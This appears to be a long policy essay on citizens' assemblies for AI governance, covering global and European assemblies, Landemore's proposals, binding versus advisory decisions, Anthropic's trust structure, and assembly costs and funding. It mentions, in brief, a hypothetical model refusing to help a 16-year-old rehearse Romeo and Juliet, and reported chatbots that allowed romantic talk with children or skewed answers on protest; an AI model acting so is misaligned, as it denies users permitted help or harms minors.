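The assembly's members came from 49 countries, so at least 144 UN member states had no members in it. They spoke 39 languages and ranged in age from 16 to 76. Only 63 described themselves as fully literate and nine could not read or write, according to Climate Action Africa's *Climate change*. An assembly on AI would need people like these, and someone would have to explain a draft model specification to them aloud in dozens of languages. A word such as "paternalistic" may have no close equivalent in some of those languages.

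This takes a lot of staff. More than 50 people supported the 100 members, who met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks. Members also received a stipend, translation and technical help. The support seems to have worked, since 98 members finished, according to Global Assembly's guide for facilitators. Participedia, a database of public participation, lists the European Climate Foundation, the Scottish Government and One Project among the backers.

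### What the Global Assembly achieved at COP26

The Global Assembly's members had little time to influence COP26. They started on October 7 and on October 30 approved an interim declaration, which went to the conference two days later. They approved the final version on December 18, five weeks after the conference ended (Global Assembly's *People’s Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth* (2021)). The negotiators had no obligation to answer either version.

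Many of the proposals were also broad. The members wanted climate change in school syllabuses, support for poorer countries during the move to clean energy, and a greater say in decisions for the people most affected. A government could agree with all of this without changing its position in the talks. The members had to answer the question "How can humanity address the climate and ecological crisis in a ...", which invited broad answers. Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly process* shows that a committee of the organizers had chosen the question.

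Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) examined the assembly's design, its members' experience and its impact in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis Evaluation Report*. According to People Powered's *Evaluation of the Global Assembly*, they found useful innovations in how the assembly included and engaged people, but also logistical difficulties, problems with representation and diversity, and a need for stronger links to policymaking. The European Climate Foundation backed the assembly and commissioned the evaluation, so the criticisms probably don't come from a wish to find fault.

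The organizers responded to the weak links by trying to make the assembly last. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, March 2025) described a global citizens' assembly that was then being set up as an institution. It would start with climate and COP30, the conference held in Brazil that November, and could later turn to AI. Community assemblies feed their conclusions into a central assembly, which is connected to global institutions. Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026) credits the organizers with launching the first global "citizens track" on climate governance at COP30. The launch shows that the organizers had a place at the conference, but not that they changed any delegation's position.

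### European Citizens' Panels

The European Union has the most regular experience with cross-border assemblies. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, convenes European Citizens' Panels of about 150 people, chosen at random from all 27 member states. A panel on democratic resilience finished in November 2026 after three sessions over three months. AI was among its subjects, and organizers collected further views at more than 500 local events and on an online platform, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*.

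The panel made 23 recommendations. Those on information and technology include helping people recognize manipulation, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *Cetățenii europeni propun 23 de recomandări pentru consolidarea democrației în UE*. The Commission promised that the proposals would "inform" its work, which does not commit it to adopting any of them.

Still, the panels have a host with the power to make law, which the Global Assembly lacked. The EU has already regulated AI across its member states, so if the Commission liked a panel's idea about chatbots, it could propose a law that applied in all 27. No host has comparable powers for the whole world. The EU also has interpreters and a budget in place before any panel begins. The representation problem is smaller too, since 150 seats for 450 million people is one for every three million.

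### The Citizens' Track

Connected by Data, a British nonprofit that campaigns for communities to have a say over data, had looked at how to run a global deliberation on AI with several partners in 2024. They set out five options:

- a citizens' review of the international AI summits and scientific reports
- an independent global assembly
- a series of dialogues in many countries
- an online process that uses technology to gather and combine views
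- adding AI to the agenda of assemblies on other subjects

The last option is by far the cheapest, and the EU's panel on democratic resilience did something similar. But members who have only a few hours for AI, among many other subjects, are unlikely to get as far as producing a rule for a model.

The campaign that followed, the Citizens' Track on AI, relies mostly on dialogues in many countries. Local groups would hold community assemblies and send the results to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where all 193 member states have a seat. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, by Davies and co-authors, calls on the people who run such forums to create "docking points", set occasions when they hear and consider the assemblies' conclusions. It also calls on funders to pay for the assemblies and for the institutions that would connect them to the UN.

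The first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, gave the campaign an official side event, where Davies and his co-authors launched their white paper and a collection of more than 80 cases of public participation in AI (University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN*). The Dialogue also has a Partnerships Hub, which UN Afghanistan describes as a voluntary space for showing initiatives until the next meeting, in New York in 2027. Neither the side event nor the Hub obliges governments to consider an assembly's conclusions. Five civil society coalitions published their own account of the Dialogue with recommendations for the next one, but CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* notes that the account contains no replies from governments or UN bodies.

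By the end of July, the campaign was planning a small delivery unit and hoped for hundreds of community assemblies before the New York meeting. It had no dedicated budget for this, according to Connected by Data (2026). In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for local organizers (Citizens' Track on AI).

Hundreds of assemblies would include far more people than a single body of 100, and would let them talk in their own languages. But communities with an organizer and some money would be heard first, so the participants might not resemble the world's population any better. Someone would also have to merge hundreds of reports into a document short enough for diplomats to read, and could leave out a great deal. The campaign wants both AI models and policies to match the public interest better, yet it directs its demands to governments, funders and practitioners. An assembly's rule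 on flattery would therefore reach a developer only if a government took it up.

### Landemore's three tiers

In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) looked to traditions such as Swiss town assemblies and Indian village councils as models for deciding about AI. They favored deliberation in as many countries as possible, ending in a global citizens' assembly and ideally combined with local referendums. In August 2026, Landemore argued that there may no longer be time for this and proposed three tiers that run at different speeds, starting with the companies.

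In the first stage, companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta use their chatbots to ask people what AI should do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. The models combine the answers into a draft constitution within months and show where regions disagree. In the second stage, people deliberate with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct the draft. The third stage consists of local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. The UN would then convene a global assembly to ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts.

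The first tier is technically plausible. In 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries and 70 languages within a week, although all of them were Claude users.

Landemore concedes that a text drawn from an unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy. She replies that many democratic constitutions began by excluding women, and that later generations corrected this instead of starting again. The comparison supports starting with an unrepresentative draft if people can actually revise it later. But such corrections can be slow. American women waited more than 130 years after the Constitution took effect for a constitutional right to vote.

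Landemore also worries about the models that would summarize people's answers. *The Economist* compared 25 models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found that they often gave more extreme answers than the average respondent. Some were more secular or individualist than any society in the survey. A summary by such a model could make the model's values look like the world's. Landemore suggests having several models debate the text so that their disagreements are recorded, but a few companies would still control all the models and ask the questions. An independent body could publish the wording of the questions and let outside researchers repeat the summary from the original answers, with names removed. This would be a stronger check than using another model from the same industry.

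### A witness for the AI race

Landemore has also proposed, with Tang, a global assembly for a different question, how fast companies should develop the most powerful models. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) compares the race between developers, and the one between the United States and China, to a stag hunt. In this standard game theory problem, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone, which is a smaller but certain meal. Here the stag is development slow enough to be safe, and the hare is the lead that one company or country gets by racing ahead.

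The logic is easier to see with invented payoffs for one developer:

| | All the others slow down | At least one other races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows down | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 3 | 3 |

If the developer thinks the others will all slow down with probability *p*, it expects a payoff of 4*p* from slowing down and 3 from racing, so it should slow down only if *p* is above 75 percent. Suppose it has five rivals and thinks each has an independent 90 percent chance of slowing down. The chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so it races, even though every developer would prefer the joint slowdown. If better monitoring raised its estimate for each rival to 95 percent, the chance that all five slow down would be 77 percent, and it would slow down too.

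Landemore and Tang think AI companies need assurance more than coercion. Assurance requires verification and a witness that all sides believe. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do the verifying. But the companies engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds the evaluators apply, which won't reassure a competitor, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

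The argument depends on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be the better choice whatever the others did, and no witness could change that. That would be a prisoner's dilemma. Landemore and Tang say the AI race is not one, because a lead that might ruin everyone is worth less than a shared slowdown. A government that expects a decisive military advantage and doubts the danger could disagree.

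Lay members also couldn't inspect a data center themselves. They could choose the evaluators, question them and publish the findings, so their contribution would be credibility, which they might not have. An assembly based on population would have about 17 Chinese members, and organizers could hardly recruit them without Beijing's permission. American officials might then doubt those members' independence, and Chinese officials could similarly doubt the independence of an assembly funded by American foundations.

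### One Project's Global AI Assembly

One Project proposes the most ambitious design, a Global AI Assembly with legal force. Citizens' assemblies would set goals and limits, including which risks are unacceptable. A body of technical experts would turn these into enforceable standards and answer to the assemblies. Cities and states would have their own assemblies for local matters, such as whether to allow a data center.

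The assembly would have no police, so One Project relies mainly on existing governments and institutions for enforcement. Advanced models need chips from a supply chain that a few democratic states control, and those states could refuse chips to a developer that broke the standards. They could also use regulation, taxes and conditions on subsidies. One Project argues that this would work without China's participation.

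It takes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as its model, but wants to avoid a system in which one powerful country can block action. The IAEA is an awkward model for that goal. Governments run it, and it inspects nuclear sites under agreements with them. When it finds that a country has broken its obligations, it can report the case to the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a response. Its inspectors have technical authority, but governments decide whether to punish a country.

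The chip supply chain would put much of the Global AI Assembly's power in similar hands. The United States would have to help enforce the assembly's rules against its own leading companies, even though Americans would hold about four in 100 seats. If it refused, the remaining states would have far less leverage. Without China, the assembly would also leave out about a sixth of the world's population and lose much of its claim to speak for humanity.

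None of these global bodies appears to have secured a host with the power to carry out its decisions. Landemore was still making the case for her consultation in October, when she discussed representation, expertise and the power of platforms with Frazier on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Landemore, 2026). The UN and Barbados then planned a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. According to Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, the summit was meant to promote practical cooperation between governments, technology experts and others, not to negotiate formal rules.

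### Local assemblies or a world declaration?

DemocracyNext, which helped design the Paris assembly, objects to global assemblies on AI because no global public authority has the means to enforce what the members decide. It prefers local and regional assemblies, close to where people use AI and attached to authorities that can act.

A city can decide which chatbot its schools buy and what instructions the chatbot follows. If a regional health service ran a mental health chatbot, an assembly there could decide how it should talk to someone with suicidal thoughts, and the service could write the rule into its contract. Members would know the local clinics and could find out within months whether the rule had helped. Regions could also choose different rules, which suits questions of tone and culture better than one rule for eight billion people.

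But a city's contract, like the federal contracts in Frazier's plan, doesn't change the chatbot that people use at home, and a small city has little influence over how a large developer trains its models. A local rule also can't protect people from harm that starts elsewhere, such as a cyberattack by a model that another country allows. If the developer responds by making a version for each jurisdiction, authoritarian governments can demand their own versions too, without consulting any assembly.

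Landemore responds to the lack of enforcement by pointing to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce the declaration when the UN General Assembly adopted it in 1948, yet governments and campaigners cite it, and states that violate it damage their reputations. She expects a global AI constitution to gain influence in the same way. Countries and companies that refused to take part could also lose access to joint safety research or to preferential supplies of chips.

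History partly supports her. The Declaration gained force, but largely because governments later wrote its principles into treaties, some of which have courts. The two main UN covenants based on it took effect only in 1976, 28 years after the Declaration, whereas developers replace their models within months. Governments would have to carry out any cutoff of research or chips, so that part of her answer needs the same willing states as One Project's plan.

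A declaration could influence companies faster, because a developer can adopt a text without waiting for a treaty. If the global assembly decided that chatbots must never pretend to be human, OpenAI could add that rule to its Model Spec the same week, and journalists could test ChatGPT against it. The company would be less likely to adopt a rule that drove users away if only its reputation were at stake.

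Landemore and One Project both include local assemblies in their designs, so their dispute with DemocracyNext is mainly about whether a global assembly is worth adding. One probably isn't needed to decide the tone of a school's chatbot, but local assemblies can't replace it for dangers that cross borders. A global assembly would still need governments to act on its decisions.

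## Should the body's decisions bind or advise?

An assembly that cannot enforce its decisions depends on its host's willingness to act, and hosts lose interest. A company or government that intends to keep its word can bind itself in advance, so that backing out later becomes slow, expensive or illegal. In the Democracy Levels framework, a decision becomes binding once the host gives up its veto, but giving up the veto has little effect unless somebody can enforce the decision.

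### How a host can tie its own hands

| Instrument | What the host has to do | Who can enforce it | How it comes undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public promise | What it announced | Customers, staff and journalists, through publicity | The host changes its mind |
| Duty to respond | Answer each recommendation with reasons | A court or regulator, if a contract or law contains the duty | The host gives empty reasons, or drops a duty it imposed on itself |
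| Contract or trust | What the text requires | The other party or the trustees | The parties amend it, it expires, or nobody sues |
| Special shares | Accept the holder's votes or vetoes | The holder | Other shareholders override or abolish the shares |
| Procurement condition | Meet a standard in order to sell to the government | The purchasing agency | A new government drops it, or the seller gives up the contracts |
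| Statute | Obey the law | Regulators, courts and sometimes injured people | The legislature repeals it, a court strikes it down, or nobody enforces it |

On November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares started trading, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Customers and employees can leave if he breaks this promise, but the promise gives them no power to enforce it.

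OpenAI has made some commitments to public officials instead. The attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions when it restructured its for-profit business in October 2025. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the company's directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders" on safety and security, and that a safety committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* reports that some of the protections went into the new company's charter. An attorney general can enforce commitments much more effectively than a disappointed customer can. But OpenAI's nonprofit parent appoints the company's directors, and at the time the two boards had the same members with one exception, so the directors were mostly supervising themselves.

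### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has given the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in the company, formal power over its board. The Trust is not a public body. According to Anthropic, existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, and the public has no part in electing or removing them. But a public body could use the same legal arrangement.

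The Trust is designed to have five trustees, with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They serve one-year terms. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs it, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined in October 2026 (Kahn, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, 2026).

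The trustees' power comes from a single Class T share, which lets them elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. It pays no dividends and generally carries no vote on other matters. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves. The share also gives them no vote on Claude's constitution, so they have to work through the directors they choose on both matters.

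Even that influence has been incomplete. In early October 2026, one of the Trust's four board seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The board therefore had three directors chosen by the Trust and three by stockholders, and the chief executive, Amodei, could break a tie. Until the trustees filled the seat, their directors could not outvote the others if he disagreed.

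*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a "failsafe", present from the start, that allowed a supermajority of stockholders to amend the Trust arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to grow over time, as the technology became more powerful.

The stock market listing then gave the founders more power. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders hold a Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder has one vote on how to use this share, so any four of them can control it. Ordinary investors can't outvote the founders or the Trust. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and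 employees together overrule the Trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he expects the Trust to run the company only once enough founders have left.

If he is right, the Trust protects Anthropic's mission from outside investors better than it protects the public from Anthropic's founders, who have the most influence over how Claude behaves. The agreement that governs the Trust was still private in early October, so outsiders could not check exactly how the trustees might lose their power.

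Formal control can also fail under pressure. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its authority to dismiss Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, campaigned for his return along with venture capitalists and OpenAI staff, and he was chief executive again five days later. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that Anthropic's general counsel assured worried investors and clients that the same could not happen there. That assurance seems to give little reason to believe the Trust could defy investors.

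A company could let a citizens' assembly hold the Class T share or choose the trustees. The assembly would then influence who runs the company, but it would need other powers to decide what the model may do.

### The French climate convention's "without filter" promise

French president Emmanuel Macron made the best-known broken promise to a citizens' assembly. In April 2019, after months of "yellow vest" protests that had begun over a fuel tax, he announced a Citizens' Convention for Climate. Its 150 members, chosen by lottery, had to find socially just ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from their 1990 level by 2030. Macron promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to a referendum, to a vote in parliament or directly into regulation. Lawyers helped the members write legal text that the government could use unchanged.

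The members delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron accepted 146 and rejected three: a lower motorway speed limit, a tax on dividends and a change to the constitution's preamble. Ministers and parliament then altered many of the others. The members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half. They also wanted a tax on cars weighing over 1,400 kilograms, and the government started it at 1,800. A planned referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution never took place because the two chambers of parliament couldn't agree on the wording.

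Counts of how many proposals France adopted differ widely. Macron's figure of 146 would make it 98 percent, while the environmental news site Reporterre calculated in March 2021 that the government had taken up only about 10 percent. Much of the gap comes from proposals that the government adopted in a weaker form. For example, France restricted flights, but less than the members asked, so whether that rule counts as a success depends on the standard used.

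In February 2021, before parliament debated the bill, the members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for its use of their proposals and 2.5 for whether its measures would come close to the emissions target. Despite their disappointment in the government, they gave citizens' conventions 7.7 as a way to improve democracy.

Macron had also promised more than he controlled. He could issue regulations himself, but he could only submit bills to parliament, whose members had their own mandate to amend them. An AI company controls its own model specification, so it would not have that excuse. If it made the same promise, outsiders could compare the specification with the assembly's text line by line and see what the company had changed.

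### The case for binding decisions

People who give up weekends to write rules will reasonably expect the rules to be used. If the host ignores them, fewer people may accept the next invitation, and those who do may put in less effort. The French members' scores only partly support this argument, because the members still believed in the method after being disappointed.

The more convincing argument for binding decisions is that a host is most likely to ignore advice when following it is expensive. OpenAI told its well-being council that it would go ahead with erotic conversations even though the council had voted unanimously against them. Shareholders who raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings met resistance for years. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control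 AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Meta might have saved money by listening earlier, but managers who reject advice often don't expect to pay for the consequences themselves.

Binding power isn't always necessary. The Paris assembly could not force the city council to adopt its homelessness bill. Officials helped draft the bill, and the council then adopted it because it wanted one.

### The case for advice only

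Directors have legal duties that they can't simply hand over to an assembly. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, the board manages a company unless the law or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. A board that agreed to obey every future decision, however damaging, would risk a lawsuit from shareholders.

Public benefit corporations such as Anthropic have more freedom, because their directors must balance stockholders' financial interests with the company's public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. But Delaware law lets only stockholders with a large enough stake sue to enforce that balance. Neither an assembly nor a parent whose child was harmed by a chatbot could sue on this ground. A company could remove much of the legal difficulty by writing an assembly's powers and their limits into its certificate of incorporation, with stockholders'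 approval.

Mistakes are a more practical problem. Suppose an assembly prohibits all romantic dialogue with minors, and the model then refuses to help a 16-year-old rehearse *Romeo and Juliet*. Engineers might be able to fix this within a day by changing the system prompt, but if only the assembly can amend the rule and it doesn't meet for three months, they have to wait. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a decision that sounds good but proves counterproductive can cause a backlash. An assembly could reduce the danger by letting staff suspend a rule for 30 days if they publish their reasons. The rule should then return automatically unless the members change it, because otherwise the company could use suspension as a permanent veto.

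If the body's decisions are binding, it may also be unclear who should answer for a bad rule. The members leave at the end of their term, and executives can blame them for whatever went wrong. Advisory decisions leave the responsibility with the company. But the public can't vote out the staff who write the rules now either, which weakens this objection.

Default decisions, which stand unless the host company follows a set veto procedure, answer many of these objections. The directors keep a veto, so they don't give up their legal duties, but they have to use it openly. How far the decisions bind the company depends on how hard the veto is to use. If the legal department can reject a rule by writing one paragraph, the company has accepted little more than a duty to respond. If the board has to vote, publish its reasons and return the rule to the members for a second decision, it will probably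 save the veto for rules it seriously objects to.

### Xiyue's division of tasks

Whether a decision should bind also depends on what it is about. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a blog post from August, divides AI governance into four tasks:

- **Stating values.** Assemblies are well suited to deciding what society wants and how much risk it will accept, and can afford to take their time.
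- **Diagnosing incidents.** Specialists should do this, because it requires speed and expertise and may involve information that is dangerous to share.
- **Responding to emergencies.** Officials should act, but within limits that an assembly has set beforehand.
- **Reviewing conduct.** Assemblies should judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately.

This division is sensible, and it suggests that binding decisions would do the most good in limiting emergency action, since such limits are of little use if officials can ignore them. An engineer's diagnosis of why a model misbehaved should never depend on a vote.

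Xiyue argues for this division but doesn't test it, though, and the first task has the same problem as Rose's plan to separate values from implementation. The post uses the French convention as an example of an assembly applying values to a shared goal. But the convention's members went well beyond stating values and proposed speed limits and vehicle weights. If they had asked only for fewer short flights, the government could have chosen two and a half hours and claimed to have followed them exactly.

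Reviewing conduct has a different weakness. Members would need an independent account of what went wrong, perhaps from the embedded evaluators, and some power to act on their conclusions. The French members reviewed the government by scoring it, but the government had no obligation to act on the result.

### When a company refuses to protect minors

Suppose a standing body decides that a companion chatbot must not engage in romantic role-play with anyone under 18. The company refuses to comply because teenagers who want this role-play pay for subscriptions.

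If the company has only made a public promise, it can say that it shares the members' concern and needs more time to study age checks. The members can then go to the press, which may well work. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Few companies would defend such a rule in public, but publicity would work less well against a subtler fault, such as a chatbot that makes users feel guilty for logging off.

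If the company has a duty to respond, it has to put its refusal in writing. It might claim that parental controls protect teenagers better. The members could ask how many parents use the controls and publish the answer, but the role-play would continue in the meantime.

A contract would let the body sue the company. A court might struggle to award damages because the members have lost no money. The contract should therefore fix a payment in advance or require the company to switch off the disputed feature while an arbitrator decides. The body would also need money for lawyers, and members who depend on the company for their budget may hesitate to take it to court.

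A trust like Anthropic's would have to act through the board. Its trustees could ask their four directors to order the ban, and replace any who refused. If the chief executive still resisted, the board could dismiss him, but it might then face the kind of revolt that brought Altman back. A special share could be more direct. If the company needed the body's consent to offer the chatbot to minors at all, it would lose all its teenage customers by refusing the ban.

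Procurement would have less effect, since the company could sell schools a separate version and leave the one that teenagers use at home unchanged.

A statute could cover every company in its territory, if the legislature agreed to turn the body's decision into law. Its effect would depend on the wording. California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires companies to take reasonable measures to keep chatbots from producing sexually explicit images for users the companies know to be minors, or from telling those users to engage in sexually explicit conduct. People injured by a violation can sue. But the law still allows romantic role-play without explicit content, so the body would need a broader one.

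A company that defied the broader law would risk lawsuits and penalties. It might challenge the law as a restriction on speech, or argue that it didn't know the user's age. A ban limited to known minors would miss some teenagers, because age detection sometimes mistakes minors for adults. A ban covering everyone under 18 would protect more of them, but it would give companies a strong reason to check every adult's age.

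## Who should pay for it?

A body that sues a company may be suing its own funder. A funder can also respond to a decision it dislikes by paying less the following year. How much this matters depends on how much the body costs to run.

### What a 100-member AI assembly would cost

The budgets of past assemblies differ widely. Climate Assembly UK had about £520,000 for 108 members, or roughly £4,800 per member, and paid them £150 a weekend. France budgeted about €5.4 million for its 150-member climate convention, or €36,000 per member, and paid members the jurors' rate of about €86 a day. The French members also met for longer, about three weeks in all.

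The example below is for a permanent American assembly that meets 12 weekends a year. All the quantities and prices are assumptions except the number of letters, which comes from EPFL's assembly in Switzerland. That assembly sent 7,000 letters to fill 40 seats.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to members | 100 people, 24 days, $250 a day | $600,000 |
| Travel, hotels, meals, child care | 100 people, 12 weekends, $700 each time | $840,000 |
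| Recruitment | 17,500 letters at $2, plus $40,000 for phone calls and the lottery | $75,000 |
| Venue | 24 days at $10,000 | $240,000 |
| Facilitation | 15 facilitators, 36 days with preparation, $800 a day | $432,000 |
| Experts | 40 witnesses at $1,500, plus $40,000 for briefing papers | $100,000 |
| Translation, two languages | Eight interpreters, 24 days, $900 a day; 500,000 written words at $0.20 | $272,800 |
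| Testing of models | 200,000 test conversations at $0.50; people check 10,000 of them at $5; two engineers at $250,000 | $650,000 |
| Staff | 12 people at $150,000, including benefits | $1,800,000 |
| Office, insurance, lawyers, audit | Lump sum | $400,000 |
| Contingency | 10 percent | $540,980 |
| **Total** | | **$5,950,780** |

The testing budget would cover 500 situations, such as a teenager asking for romantic role-play. Four times a year, each of five models would be tested 20 times on every situation. Most of the money would go to engineers rather than to running the models.

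Staff, testing and the office account for more than half of the costs before contingency, and the assembly would have to pay for them even in a year when members hardly met. Paying members $100 a day instead of $250 would save only $360,000 and make it harder for people on low wages to serve. The number of languages affects the total cost much more. If the assembly worked in 39 languages, as the Global Assembly's members did, translation at the same prices would raise the total to about $11.4 million, not counting any longer flights.

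### Meta's irrevocable trust

Meta has spent far more than this on its Oversight Board. It initially committed $130 million, according to Axios' *Facebook spends $130 million to fund content oversight board* (2019), and promised another $150 million in 2022. The Oversight Board explained at the time that Meta can't take this money back and that the trust holding it can spend it only on the board. The trustees also oversee the board's staff and help appoint its members. The board had about 80 staff, according to its *2022 Annual Report*.

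The cuts began in 2024. That April, Meta's Oversight Board warned some employees that they might lose their jobs (GigaLaw's *Meta Plans to Reduce Number of Staff Working on Oversight Board*). Social Media Today expected the board to hear fewer cases as a result. Meta added $30 million that year, which was supposed to keep the board running through 2027, according to the board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*.

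In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had significantly reduced the board's funding, planned further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. In May, board co-chair Carozza announced new money to secure the board's operations through 2028 in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*. He did not give the amount, which CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028* reports as $13 million. CNA also reports that Meta committed in 2024 to at least $30 million a year for three years, while InnovationAus puts the figure at $35 million. Either way, the new money is less than half of what Meta promised for one year, so the board will have to shrink, draw on money already in the trust, or both.

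The board sharply criticized Meta's new content rules in April 2025, but there is no evidence that Meta cut the board's funding in retaliation. Platformer links the cuts to the cost of AI infrastructure and to a shift from human moderators to automated systems. Still, when board members next criticize Meta, they will know that it must soon decide whether to fund the board in 2029. That could lead them to soften their wording even if no one at Meta threatens them.

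The trust also limits what the board can do with the money. *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026), citing Engadget, reports that the board wants to work with AI companies, but that this would require changes to its legal documents and Meta had not moved forward with those changes. In July 2026, the board went ahead with a study of ten AI models, including one of Meta's, and found that they were more likely to discourage protest against governments that restrict speech than against those that allow it. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reports that Meta had no role in the research and that no other company had publicly shown interest in working with the board.

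The law review article *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* describes the board as a body that "exists at the whim of its creator". The trust that funds the board reduces that dependence, since Meta can't take back what it has paid in, but Meta still decides whether to pay more.

A company could give up that choice by funding an endowment. If investments earn 4 percent a year above inflation, an endowment of about $150 million would cover the cost of the assembly in the table indefinitely. Meta promised the same amount to its Oversight Board in 2022, but the board's costs were far too high for investment returns to cover.

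### Levies on an industry

A levy spreads the cost over many companies. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority gets most of its money from a levy of 0.1 percent on the cost of advertising space. A separate company collects the levy and doesn't tell the authority who has paid, so its staff can't favor advertisers that pay more.

At the same rate, AI developers would need combined sales of about $6 billion to pay for the assembly in the table. The levy would add two cents to a $20 subscription. Keeping the payers anonymous would achieve little, because a few very large developers would pay most of the levy and everyone would know which ones.

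British newspapers pay for IPSO through the Regulatory Funding Company, which the publishers control. It collects their fees and agrees IPSO's budget of a few million pounds a year. The publishers can't overturn a ruling, but they can limit how many investigations IPSO can afford. Because the levy is voluntary, a company can also leave. Northern & Shell left the previous press regulator in 2011 after it stopped paying its subscription.

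FINRA is in a stronger position because American brokers have to belong to it. It raises over $1 billion a year, mostly in fees. It also keeps the fines it imposes, which could tempt it to fine firms for the income. To counter this, FINRA restricts what it may spend fines on and publishes how it spent them each year. An AI body with the power to fine developers would need a similar rule, or could hand the fines to the treasury.

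### Public budgets

Taxpayers fund the permanent bodies in Ostbelgien and Paris, so neither depends on a company it might criticize. But the politicians these bodies advise control the money. In Ostbelgien, members who want another expert or an extra weekend of meetings depend on parliament's staff to arrange it.

A law can create a permanent body without securing its future. In March 2024, Brussels passed an ordinance establishing a permanent climate assembly of 100 citizens, with the region's environment agency as its secretariat. El Herfi and colleagues found in October 2025 that the assembly was still not fully established, and that the regional elections of June 2024 had raised doubts about its future. The assembly was the project of one minister, whereas parliaments had started most of the other bodies they compared. By contrast, Vorarlberg, an Austrian region whose constitution commits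 it to participatory democracy, has held thirteen regional assemblies since 2011.

Oregon is a clearer case of a legal mandate without money. In 2011, the state made permanent its Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a small panel chosen by lottery studies a ballot measure and summarizes it for other voters. The legislature provided no regular funding, so the review depended on donations, which in 2018 were too small to pay for a statewide panel.

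### Foundations and AI companies as donors

Philanthropy can pay to start a body before any government or company is ready to fund it. Parliament contributed only £120,000 to Climate Assembly UK, while two foundations gave £200,000 each. One of them, the European Climate Foundation, works to cut emissions. Its funding gave opponents an easy way to question the result, though it doesn't show that the foundation influenced the members. An AI assembly that took money from a foundation campaigning to slow AI development would face the same suspicion.

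Impress, the smaller British press regulator, tried to distance itself from its donor by receiving the money through an independent trust. The donor was a charity set up by the family of Max Mosley, who had won a privacy case against the *News of the World*. It promised £3.8 million over four years. Newspapers still called Impress Mosley's regulator, although he had no say in its rulings.

The organizations that run public deliberation on AI often work closely with the companies they might need to criticize. OpenAI gave $100,000 to each of the ten teams in its Democratic Inputs program. The AI & Democracy Foundation, which maintains the Democracy Levels, has supported pilots at several leading AI developers. In its public description, the foundation lists its staff and board members but not its donors, and doesn't make clear whether the developers paid for this work. Readers have good reason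 to want to know, since the Levels are a tool for judging those same companies.

Foundations are also close to the people they fund. *AI and Democracy* (Shevin, Born and Kirby, 2026) draws on interviews the Packard Foundation commissioned with 40 people, including Ovadya and staff from several other foundations. It discloses that it mentions some of Packard's grantees, that two of its authors work for Packard, and that the third serves on the board of a group whose representative they interviewed. The report deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but they also show how hard it would be to find a fully independent evaluator in such a small field.

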